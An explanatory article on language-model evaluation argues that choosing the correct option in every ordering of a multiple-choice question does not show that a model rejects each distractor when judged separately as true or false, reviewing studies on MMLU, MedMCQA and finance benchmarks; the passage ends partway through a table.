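# Why invariant multiple-choice answers do not establish reliability in language models: the gap between choosing an option and judging each one true or false

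## Multiple-choice questions, true/false statements and invariant answers

A multiple-choice question comes with a short list of possible answers, from which the test-taker picks one. Examining boards like the format because it is quick to mark, and researchers use it for the same reason to find out what large language models know. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, call multiple choice the most popular format for testing how models answer questions.

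A model can pick the right answer for a poor reason, such as favouring whichever option comes first. A common precaution is to shuffle the options and ask again. If the model picks the same correct answer in every order, it seems to know that answer, but it may not know that the others are wrong. Asking about each answer separately, without the list, tests this. The two tests can give conflicting results.

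The *key* is the option that the answer sheet marks as correct, and a *distractor* is any option it marks as incorrect. The definitions refer to the answer sheet rather than the truth because answer sheets sometimes contain mistakes. A question usually has one key and several distractors. The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops examinations for doctors in the United States, allows for three to seven distractors.

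Two large collections of such questions, MMLU and MedMCQA, matter for what follows. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students gathered them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. MedMCQA is larger and purely medical. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, took its 193,155 questions from Indian entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests, and kept only questions with exactly four options. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, still includes it.

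### Reading a model's answer

A human candidate answers a multiple-choice question by ticking a box, but a language model produces text, or probabilities for text, which the researcher has to convert into a choice of option. Researchers usually do this in one of two ways.

One way is to let the model write its reply and then find the option in it. This is trivial if the reply is just "C", but a longer reply has to be interpreted. *Mind the Gap* (2025) lists several common methods, including having a second language model read the reply and extract the choice.

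The other method uses the model's token probabilities instead of a written reply. *Tokens* are words or pieces of words, and at each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Hendrycks and colleagues placed up to five solved examples before each question and ended the question with the word "Answer:". They then looked up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at that point and counted the most probable of these as the model's answer. This was a sensible procedure for the models of the time. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, so researchers ranked the probabilities of the options.

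With chatbots the two readings can disagree. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *My Answer is C* that a model with conversational training may open with "Sure" or decline to answer a sensitive question, and in both cases the reply doesn't begin with an option letter. A reply that does begin with a letter can still be misread. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is an article and the choice is C.

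A model can appear to favour an option it was unlikely to write. In an invented example, a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 as its next token, the letter A 0.03, and B, C and D 0.02 between them. A researcher who looks only at the letters divides A's probability by their total, 0.05, and records that the model chose A with 60% confidence. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Scoring the Wrong Question* and recommend checking the total itself, which they call the option mass. Here it is only 0.05, a sign that the model was about to write something else.

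As with multiple-choice questions, a researcher can read a true/false answer from the model's written "yes" or "no" or from the probabilities of the two words. If the multiple-choice answer comes from letter probabilities and the true/false answer from written text, a conflict between them may be due to this difference in method.

### One question in several forms

The running example is the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with the options Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Here it is with the options in two orders.

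| Letter | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra | Perth |
| B | Sydney | Melbourne |
| C | Melbourne | Canberra |
| D | Perth | Sydney |
| **Correct answer** | **A (Canberra)** | **C (Canberra)** |

Four options can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. An *invariant answer* is a choice of the same option text in every order the researcher tested, whether that was all 24 or only a few. The letter of that option may change. A model that answers A to the first list and C to the second has given an invariant answer, but one that answers A both times has not, because it picked Canberra once and Perth once.

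An invariant answer may be wrong. A model that picks Sydney in all 24 orders is as invariant as one that always picks Canberra. Invariance also differs from what Li and colleagues call consistency, the degree to which a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Repeating a question with the options in the same order cannot expose a preference for the first position, because the same option comes first every time.

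*True/false conversion* turns one question with *k* options into *k* separate items, and in each item the model judges whether one option is correct. The Australian question becomes four items, and the model receives each one without the other three.

| Item | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Yes |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No |
| Is Melbourne the capital of Australia? | No |
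| Is Perth the capital of Australia? | No |

Suppose a model answers yes, yes, no, no, correctly accepting the key but also accepting Sydney. The *distractor acceptance rate* is the share of converted distractors that the model calls true, here one in three. The *all-options-correct rate* is the share of questions on which the model accepts the key and rejects every distractor, so this question counts as a failure.

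### Comparing options and judging one

Picking from the list requires a *relative judgement* about which option is best supported. When each option is converted into a true/false statement, the model has to make an *absolute judgement* about whether that option is true, with no other option to compare it with.

Exam writers have long distinguished choosing the best option from judging each option true or false. In an example from NBME, a 32-year-old man comes in ten days after a respiratory infection with weakness that has been getting worse for four days, and the candidate must name the most likely diagnosis. The key is Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the distractors include myasthenia gravis and poliomyelitis. NBME places all five diagnoses on a line from least to most likely and notes that experts would consider each distractor somewhat likely, but less likely than the key. That is enough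 to make the question fair, because the candidate only has to identify the most likely diagnosis and the distractors need not be strictly false.

NBME contrasts this with an older kind of question, in which the candidate had to mark every option that was true. The candidate must then not only order the options along the line but also decide how far along it an option has to lie to count as true. The equivalent for a language model is its *threshold*, the level of support above which it calls a statement true. Two models could rank the four cities identically and still give different verdicts on Sydney because one has a lower threshold. A model could also have a *yes-bias*, a tendency to say yes whatever the statement.

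NBME objects that where candidates place the cutoff between true and false may have nothing to do with clinical expertise, since they end up guessing what the question writer had in mind. It now uses only questions with one best answer. By the same reasoning, a model might fail the converted items because it places the cutoff somewhere unexpected, not because it lacks medical knowledge. This is a strong objection for the diagnosis question, since the facts given don't clearly settle whether the patient has myasthenia gravis. It carries very little weight for the Australian question, because no reasonable cutoff would make it true that Sydney is the capital.

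### The inference in dispute

Three claims about a model and a question are easy to run together:

1. The model chooses the key.
2. The model chooses the key in every order of the options.
3. The model judges every option correctly when asked about each one separately.

The second claim includes the first if the original order was among those tested. The third neither follows from the other two nor implies either of them. For example, a model could judge all four cities correctly one at a time, then pick Perth from the list because it came first.

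The disputed inference runs from the second claim to the third. Each of the 24 choices shows that Canberra came out ahead of the other three options, but not how far behind Sydney was or whether it lay above the threshold. Asking in more orders adds evidence of the same kind. The third claim requires a further premise, that a model rules out the other options when it accepts the key. Whether models do this is a question for experiment, though we tend to assume it because a person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that Australia has only one, will say no to Sydney without further study.

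In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ask, "Does Invariability Imply Reliability?" They argue that earlier researchers tried to stop models' answers from changing with the order of options because they assumed that this invariance could stand in for reliability. To test the assumption, they first kept only the questions on which a model had chosen the key in every order. They then converted the options into separate items, expecting "Yes" for the key and "No" for each distractor. If the assumption were sound, the models should have been close to perfect on both, but they often answered "Yes" to distractors.

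### Two meanings of reliability

"Reliability" here means that the model gives correct answers when someone asks for the same knowledge in another form. A model that picks Canberra from every list but then agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia is unreliable in this sense.

Test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with examinations and their scores, uses "reliability" to mean consistency, whether or not the answers are correct. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines it as the extent to which scores are consistent across different occasions, editions of a test or raters. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define it more generally as the consistency of scores over replications of the measurement. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable in this sense, and so is the model that picks Sydney every time. Lee and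 Harris state that a systematic bias can lower a test's validity, roughly its capacity to measure what it is meant to measure, without affecting its reliability.

They also stress that no single definition of a replication is the right one. The investigator decides which conditions may vary, depending on what the scores are for. If a replication is defined as the same question with its options in a new order, then an invariant answer is perfectly reliable more or less by definition. So a test theorist could answer yes to Wang and colleagues' question without conceding anything about Sydney, because the disagreement would only be about the meaning of "reliability". In test theory reliability is a property of scores, whereas in the dispute about language models it is supposed to be a property of the model. That dispute is about whether good multiple-choice scores justify a conclusion about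 other ways of asking, which is closer to what a test theorist would call validity. From here on, "reliability" has the meaning used in the dispute about language models, and "repeatable" is used for the test-theory meaning.

The distinction matters because people mostly don't give language models a list of answers to choose from. Li and colleagues point out that users often want an answer in the model's own words. One of the datasets they use, on maternity and infant care, includes each question in multiple-choice, true/false and open-ended form.

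Suppose a couple planning a family have read that cystic fibrosis is X-linked, meaning that its gene sits on the X chromosome, and they ask a chatbot whether this is true. The disease is actually autosomal recessive, so a child normally has to inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. If the chatbot answers yes, the couple may see no reason to have the father tested. In an exam, cystic fibrosis might appear as a distractor beside Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which is X-linked, and a model would get the mark for ranking Duchenne first. The couple's question gives the model a single statement and nothing to rank it against. Correct choices in every order of the exam options therefore don't show how likely the model is to answer yes to the couple.

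## What tests of answer invariance measure and what they miss

To test invariance, a researcher asks the same question with the options in several orders and, after each reply, checks which option text the chosen letter referred to. The table shows the replies of two invented models to the Australian question, with its options in four different orders.

| Options A to D | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
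| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth | A (Canberra) | A (Canberra) |
| Perth, Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | B (Canberra) | A (Perth) |
| Melbourne, Perth, Canberra, Sydney | C (Canberra) | A (Melbourne) |
| Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, Canberra | D (Canberra) | A (Sydney) |

Only Model 1's answer is invariant.

The four orders in the table are *rotations*, meaning that each one moves the last option of the previous order to the front. Researchers like rotations because they put every option in every position exactly once, and there are only as many rotations as options. A question with ten options has ten rotations but 3,628,800 possible orders.

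Testing only rotations takes fewer runs, but it can miss some effects of order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines the *flip rate* as the share of questions on which the chosen text changes with the order, and notes that the flip rate over rotations is only a lower bound on the rate over all orders. In the table, Sydney comes directly after Canberra three times and never directly before it. A model that went wrong only when Sydney came directly before Canberra would therefore choose the same answer in every rotation.

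The order of the options a model has practically ruled out can still affect its answer. On twenty-option questions, *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) left a model's three leading candidates in place and shuffled only the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still changed 15.3% of its answers, compared with 17.8% when all twenty options were shuffled. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 11.0%.

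### What a guesser would score

A program that makes a new random guess each time it receives a four-option question picks the correct answer in any one order with probability 1/4, so it does so in all four rotations of the options with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. It picks the same option text all four times, right or wrong, with probability 4 × 1/256 = 1/64. On the 15,908 questions of MMLU, it would give about 249 invariant answers by chance, of which about 62 would be correct. Over all 24 orders, the chance of picking the correct answer every time falls to about one in 280 trillion.

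A program that always answers "A" also has an average accuracy of 25%, because the correct option is in position A in one of the four rotations, or in six of the 24 possible orders. But like Model 2, it never gives an invariant answer.

A program that always picks the alphabetically first option will pick Canberra in all 24 orders without any information about Australia. On a large set of questions, the correct answer comes first alphabetically about a quarter of the time, so the program's average accuracy is also about 25%.

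| Way of answering | Average accuracy | Same text in all four rotations | Key in all four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess afresh each time | 25% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Always answer "A" | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick the first option in the alphabet | about 25% | 100% | about 25% |

Reordering the options exposes guessing and a habit of choosing the same letter, but not a rule such as choosing the option that comes first alphabetically. Any fixed preference among the option texts passes the test, whether it is based on knowledge, option length or the presence of a particular word.

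The test also gets harder as the number of orders increases. If a model picks the correct option with probability 0.9 in each order, independently of the others, it will pick it in all four of four orders 66% of the time, but in all 24 only 8% of the time. Real answers aren't independent across orders, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they are a reason not to compare an "invariant" answer from three orders with one from 24. Most of the studies below used three or four orders.

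### Letters and positions

Before 2022, researchers usually had a language model score the text of each option separately, without showing it the other options, and counted the most probable text as its answer. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, proposed listing the options with letters, as in an exam, so that the model could compare them. This works only if the model can link each letter to its text, an ability they call *symbol binding*. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow as option A. The model has to choose "yellow" and then produce the letter A.

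GPT-3 often failed at the second step. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, it chose A, which was pizza. When Robinson and colleagues reversed the order, it chose A again, which was now French beans. They then asked models 100 school-science questions, each in all 24 orders, and recorded how often a model chose its most frequent answer, identified by text rather than letter. A model that always answers "A" scores 25%. GPT-2 scored close to that, while Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, both developed by OpenAI from GPT-3, were far more stable than GPT-3 itself.

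On the full set of 500 science questions, Codex's accuracy was 83.0% with lettered options and at best 65.6% when Robinson and colleagues scored each option's text separately. GPT-3 did worse with letters, at 41.4% compared with 57.4%. Robinson and colleagues also noted that a model can perform badly and still get a high score on their measure if it answers consistently.

A model that links letters and texts poorly may default to a particular letter. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) describes fine-tuned models that chose their preferred letter over the letter of the correct option. According to Ok and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had identified a preference for particular letters as a primary cause of the problem, alongside position effects that varied with the model and the task. *Bits or permutations?* (2026)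 reports that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options. They suspected that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices.

Ok and colleagues ran 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found that answers mostly changed on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. In a typical case, when a question with a changing answer is compared with one whose answer is stable, the changing one has the smaller gap between those two probabilities about 85% of the time. They leave open whether uncertainty inside the model causes the changes.

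These early results come from older models, and recent frontier models are much more stable on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared the original order with a shuffled one on questions from the admission test for American law schools. Frontier models changed their answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, and small models on 25% to 30%. But *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports a strong position bias in GPT-6 Luna on a task about the locations of images, although the model's accuracy was only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher in the original order than in shuffled ones.

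An answer can also change at random, since a chatbot may reply differently to the same prompt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore collected 50 replies for each order of the options and took the majority answer. It used 48 difficult science questions, each with the options in the original order and two random ones. The text of the majority answer stayed the same across the orders for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1, so 50 repetitions in one order would have missed a good deal of instability. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, though the uncertainty ranges overlap because there were so few questions.

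Reordering the options is the right way to detect a model's preference for certain letters or positions. *CodeReviewQA* (2025), a test of how well models understand code reviews, included only models whose answers agreed enough across orders to show that they could link letters to option texts, so that a low score wouldn't merely reflect trouble with the letters.

### Stability and accuracy

More accurate models generally change their answers less often. Across the model and benchmark combinations that Ok and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95.

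Part of this is arithmetic. If a model's answer to a question changes, at least one of the answers must be wrong, because a question has only one key. With *K* options, *K* rotations and an average accuracy of *A*, this gives

flip rate ≤ *K*(1 − *A*).

A model with 95% accuracy that gives 400 answers to 100 four-option questions gets 20 of them wrong, so its answers can change on at most 20 questions. Ok and colleagues found the same association between accuracy and stability where this limit doesn't constrain the results, so the two do tend to go together.

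The formula works in one direction only: it says nothing about the accuracy of a model whose answers never change.

Accuracy can also stay about the same when many answers change. In the law-school test, a quarter or more of the small models' answers changed after the shuffle, but the models lost about as many correct answers as they gained, so their scores barely moved.

Counting how often a model picks each letter doesn't solve the problem either. Ok and colleagues prove that, when every option visits every position equally often, the unevenness of these counts is the flip rate multiplied by how strongly the changing answers lean towards particular letters. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in four rotations. The first changes its answer on 40 questions and leans mildly towards A, while the second changes on only ten but answers "A" every time on those ten. With suitable numbers,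 both end up with 130 A's and 90 each of B, C and D:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a stable answer | 60 | 90 |
| Answers from these, per letter | 60 | 90 |
| Questions with a changing answer | 40 | 10 |
| Answers from these (A, B, C, D) | 70, 30, 30, 30 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Total (A, B, C, D) | 130, 90, 90, 90 | 130, 90, 90, 90 |

The first model has four times as many unstable answers, and the letter counts give no hint of it.

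Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested whether making answers more stable also makes them more accurate. They gave 1,140 MMLU questions to four small models and tried several ways of obtaining an answer. In one, the model wrote an answer before seeing the options, then matched it to one of them. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6%, while accuracy barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.6%.

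A more extreme method kept the hidden options but replaced the second step with a program that picked the option most similar in wording to the free answer. Since the program ignores position, the flip rate is zero by construction. Accuracy collapsed:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question | Flip rate, ordinary question | Accuracy, matching by similarity | Flip rate, matching by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
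| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 44.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 40.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 37.4% | 0% |

Hanna and Feng counted a question as wrong when the method produced no usable answer, which accounts for some of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini had 155 such questions, and excluding them would raise its accuracy to only 54%. A crude matching program wouldn't be expected to improve accuracy, but the result shows that answers can have a flip rate of zero even when half of them are wrong. The models tested are small, and Hanna and Feng don't claim that the figures carry over to larger ones.

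Less artificial remedies have a similar weakness. Ok and colleagues examined a method that asks each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option's text, and picks the text with the highest product. The method eliminated about a third of the cases in which the answer changed with the order, but partly because the model now chose the same wrong option in every order. A researcher who looked only at the flip rate would count that as an improvement.

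### Wrong answers in every order

Real models have shown preferences that look almost as crude as those of the invented alphabetical program. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) tested 26 small open models on 885 statements, including facts, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and stereotypes. The models had to say whether each statement was true by choosing "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" or "Prefer not to answer".

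With the options in that order, 13 of the models wrote "A" almost every time. This could have been a preference for the letter or for the word "Yes", so Khatun and Brown ran the statements again with the options in random order. In 11 of the 13 models, the answers were spread over all four options, which showed that these models had been choosing the letter.

Other models kept choosing "Yes" wherever it appeared among the options. Khatun and Brown count five such models from the written replies and four from the letter probabilities. They report that "Yes" was the correct answer to 49 statements, but the categories in their table add up to 149 (142 facts and seven controversial statements), or 17% of the collection. A model that always answered "Yes" would pass a reordering test on all 885 statements but be right on only about one in six.

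Khatun and Brown compared how often each model chose each option with and without shuffling, but didn't test every statement in every order. Their result therefore describes overall frequencies, and a few individual answers may well have changed. They also tested only small models from 2023.

A preference for certain texts can be more sensible than this and still cause errors. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 60 patient descriptions, with four recommendations, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department, presented in all 24 orders. The models kept the same letter no more often than chance would produce, but they kept the same recommendation in about 64%, 80% and 83% of the reordered questions, compared with 25% expected by chance.

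An answer that stays the same after reordering could reflect medical knowledge or a bias towards a particular recommendation, and reordering can't distinguish the two. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, showed signs of a bias. With the options in their original order, it often recommended seeing a doctor within a few weeks when the correct answer was within 24 to 48 hours. Its accuracy was 55.0% in that order and averaged 69.8% after shuffling, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues attribute its errors to the combination of a preferred recommendation and the original layout.

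The most detailed figures for recent large models come from finance. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional finance exams, and the fourth, FinQA, contains calculation questions with free-form answers. Each question was altered in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, replacing their letters, or rewording or translating the question, with three variants of each kind.

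One observation in their data consists of a question, one kind of alteration, and the model's answers to the original and the three variants. They collected 23,170 of these and gave each one a consistency score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that all the answers agree. They then compared the consistency of the answers with their correctness:

| Consistency | Correct | Incorrect | Share incorrect |
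|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Of the 2,014 errors, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8. Someone without an answer key who tried to remove errors by keeping only answers this consistent would still have kept most of the errors.

Consistency was related to correctness, even though 60% of the errors had high consistency. About 90% of all observations had high consistency, so about 90% of the errors would have had it too if the two were unrelated. Inconsistent answers were wrong about one time in three, and consistent ones about one time in 17. Zhang and colleagues express this as odds, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct ones. The odds of error were 801/1,577, or 0.51, for inconsistent answers and 1,213/19,579, or 0.062, for consistent ones, a ratio of about 8.2. Keeping only the consistent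 answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

When the alteration was a new order of options, there were 136 consistent errors, and in every one of them the model had given the same wrong answer all four times. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an important finding, but it follows from their score. They calculate consistency as

1 − *H*/log *n*,

where *n* is the number of answers and *H* is their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. With four answers, only five scores are possible:

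| Pattern of the four answers | Consistency |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| Three the same, one different | 0.59 |
| Two and two | 0.5 |
| Two the same, two others different | 0.25 |
| All different | 0 |

A score of at least 0.8 already requires four identical answers, so it couldn't have turned out otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues report that their result hardly depends on where they set the threshold for consistency, since the share of consistent errors levels off once the threshold reaches 0.6. For multiple-choice questions, the share must level off there because no score between 0.59 and 1 is possible. They also report that the wrong answers were identical in 77.7% of all consistent errors, which leaves 271 where they weren't. FinQA, the only dataset without answer options, accounts for exactly 271 consistent errors, so the 77.7% appears to be the share of consistent errors that came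 from multiple-choice questions.

None of this affects the main count. The 136 errors persisted when the options were reordered, and they come from two models that were near the frontier when released. But they were tested in only three random orders besides the original, and some might have disappeared in one of the other 20.

Agreement with a second model is weaker evidence against such errors than it looks. The two models shared 159 consistent errors, while Zhang and colleagues expected about 45 if the models had failed independently. Some of this excess is to be expected, because some questions are harder than others for every model, and two good models will also agree against the answer sheet wherever the sheet is wrong.

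### Other kinds of consistency

A model that gives the same answer when the options are reordered may not do so when the question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and gave them to 13 models, the newest from 2025. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. But in the worst case, for 23% of the questions, exactly one of two answers was correct: the answer to the original wording or the majority answer across the rewordings. The questions were free-response, so option letters and positions could not have caused the instability.

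Another kind of consistency is whether a model agrees with itself when it writes something and then judges it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept. They then asked the same model whether its product had that property. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the six-yard line of a football pitch as an example with certain attributes, such as being clearly marked, then denied that it had all of them. The tests covered 491 concepts. Because some agreement occurs by chance, Mancoridis and Hitzig rescaled the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes/no judgement, 75% agreement becomes 0.5.

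Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared the scores with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher consistency scores repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for their accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, which averaged about 90%. They estimate that a consistency score 0.1 higher is associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

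The data are observational, so they don't show that consistency makes models worse. The association also appears only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, the concepts it answered more consistently weren't noticeably those on which it made more mistakes (p = 0.66). The analysis has 440 combinations of model and concept, but the association rests on a comparison of only ten models, which differ in many ways besides consistency.

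A tendency to agree could also explain at least part of the result, because a model that approves of almost anything will usually approve of its own work and so look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their scores don't fully separate consistency from this tendency. The association also weakened substantially when they left out one test, in which the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that accepts incomplete reasoning might well leave out a safety warning when it advises a patient, which is one of the mistakes in the medical collection.

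They also didn't test whether answers stay the same when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues did, and found that the more stable models were more accurate. The medical result is therefore no reason to prefer a model whose answers change with the order. It does count against treating "consistency" as a single quality, because a model that scores well on one kind may not score well on another or make fewer mistakes.

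## Judging each option separately after an invariant correct answer

Wang and colleagues tested seven language models to find out whether a model that chooses the correct answer however the options are ordered also rejects the incorrect options. They first released the study in 2024 and published it in January 2025 in the proceedings of COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

### How the experiment worked

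Wang and colleagues drew their questions from MMLU and MedMCQA and left out questions that test reasoning, such as mathematics problems. This makes the results easier to interpret, because a calculation error can't explain a wrong verdict on a distractor.

The models were Meta's LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or earlier. The last number in a LLaMA name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

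Each model first answered the questions with the options in every possible order. For each model, Wang and colleagues then kept only the questions it had answered correctly every time. They converted these questions into true/false items, skipping options such as "None of the above", which mean nothing without the rest of the list.

Finally, they scored keys (correct options) and distractors (incorrect options) separately. A single overall score would be misleading because three out of four converted statements are false, so a program that always answers "No" would score 75%. Separate scores would show the problem, since the program would get 0% on keys and 100% on distractors.

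### Why the filter matters

Suppose a model picks Sydney from a list of options for the capital of Australia, and also says yes when asked separately whether Sydney is the capital. Its two answers agree, and we learn only that it doesn't know the capital. Many accepted distractors would be of this kind if we didn't keep only the questions that the model answers correctly in every option order. After this filter, each accepted distractor conflicts with the model's own correct choice. The filter also removes nearly all lucky guesses and answers that depend on position.

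Because of the filter, each model is tested on a different set of questions. A question can pass only if the model answers it correctly with the options in their original order. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o answered 72.7% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly, and LLaMA 2 13B answered 43.2%. If these figures come from the same sample as the filtered questions, they are upper limits on the share that passed for each model.

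The questions that a weaker model answers correctly and invariantly are probably easier on average, and their distractors may be easier to reject too. If so, the comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are. Scoring all seven models only on the questions that all seven had answered correctly and invariantly would have removed this problem, though it might have left few questions.

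Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions passed for each model, which makes small differences hard to judge. With 100 questions and 300 distractors, a score of 73% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 1.6 points. Both margins assume the statements are independent, but three distractors from the same question probably aren't.

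The experiment also converted only the questions that the model answered correctly in every option order, so the results can't be compared with those for questions that failed this test. A model probably rejects distractors more often after an invariant correct answer than after one that changes with the order. The experiment can show that invariance doesn't guarantee correct judgements of the other options, but it can't show how much evidence invariance provides that those judgements are correct.

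### The results

The table gives *zero-shot* MMLU results, meaning the prompt contained no solved examples. Accuracy on distractors is the percentage of distractors that the model correctly answered "No" to, so the distractor acceptance rate is 100% minus this figure.

| Model | Accuracy on keys | Accuracy on distractors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 70.3% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% |
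| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% |

All seven models did worse on distractors than on keys. LLaMA 3 70B accepted almost every key, but it also accepted 58.3% of the distractors, on questions where it had never chosen a distractor from the list. GPT-4o had the best result, accepting 27% of the distractors.

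Random guessing would score 50% in both columns, and both LLaMA 3 models scored below that on distractors. Their verdicts were still informative, because they labeled keys true much more often than distractors. The low distractor scores could partly reflect a bias toward labeling options true.

Models that were better at choosing the correct option weren't always better at rejecting the wrong ones. LLaMA 3 70B beat LLaMA 3 8B on ordinary multiple-choice questions from both MMLU and MedMCQA, but rejected fewer distractors in both. The difference in rejection rates was two percentage points on MMLU and about ten on MedMCQA, where the 70B model rejected 42.3% of distractors and the 8B model rejected 52.7%. The 70B model probably faced harder questions, so this doesn't prove that it would be worse than the 8B model at judging the same statements.

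The medical results were similar overall. On MedMCQA, zero-shot accuracy ranged from 70.5% to 92.4% on keys and from 42.3% to 80.2% on distractors. GPT-4o again had the highest accuracy on distractors. It accepted 19.8% of distractors and 88.7% of keys, both lower rates than on MMLU.

Wang and colleagues also ran the true/false items with two solved examples in the prompt, one with a correct option and one with an incorrect option, in case the models hadn't understood what the items required. The effect on distractors was small and mixed, so if the models had misunderstood the items, two examples didn't fix the problem. Accuracy rose in ten of the 14 combinations of model and collection and fell in four, with changes between −5.5 and +5.2 points. LLaMA 3 8B gained the most, going from 43.7% to 48.9% on MMLU. LLaMA 3 70B lost the most, dropping from 42.3% to 36.8% on MedMCQA, the lowest distractor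 score in the study. GPT-4o fell from 73.0% to 70.2% on MMLU.

Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that models may choose the least incorrect option without ruling out the rest. Some accepted distractors may be true because answer keys contain mistakes, but these would have to be very common to explain acceptance rates of 27% to 58%.

### How many questions a model gets entirely right

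The published rates are per statement, but the inference from invariant choices to correct judgements concerns whole questions. The rates do give per-question averages. If every question has three distractors, LLaMA 3 70B accepts an average of 3 × 0.583 = 1.75 of them per question, and GPT-4o accepts 3 × 0.27 = 0.81. Counting correct answers too, LLaMA 3 70B accepts about 2.7 of the four options and GPT-4o about 1.8, when exactly one is supposed to be correct.

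The share of questions on which the model judges every option correctly is harder to obtain, because it depends on how the errors are distributed across questions. If GPT-4o's MMLU set had 100 questions, with 300 incorrect options, the model would have accepted 81 of those options and rejected about five of the 100 correct ones.

In the worst case, the 81 accepted distractors and five rejected keys all belong to different questions, so GPT-4o makes a mistake on 86 questions and judges every option correctly on only 14. In the best case, GPT-4o accepts all three distractors on 27 questions, and the five rejected keys belong to those same questions, so it judges every option correctly on the other 73.

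In general, if a model accepts a share *a* of the keys and rejects a share *r* of the distractors, its all-options-correct rate *C* must satisfy

max(0, *a* − 3(1 − *r*)) ≤ *C* ≤ min(*a*, *r*).

If all the verdicts were independent, the rate would be *a* × *r*³, or about 37% for GPT-4o (0.951 × 0.73³).

| Model (MMLU, zero-shot) | Distractors accepted per question | Lowest possible all-options-correct rate | Rate if verdicts are independent | Highest possible rate |
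|---|---|---|---|---|
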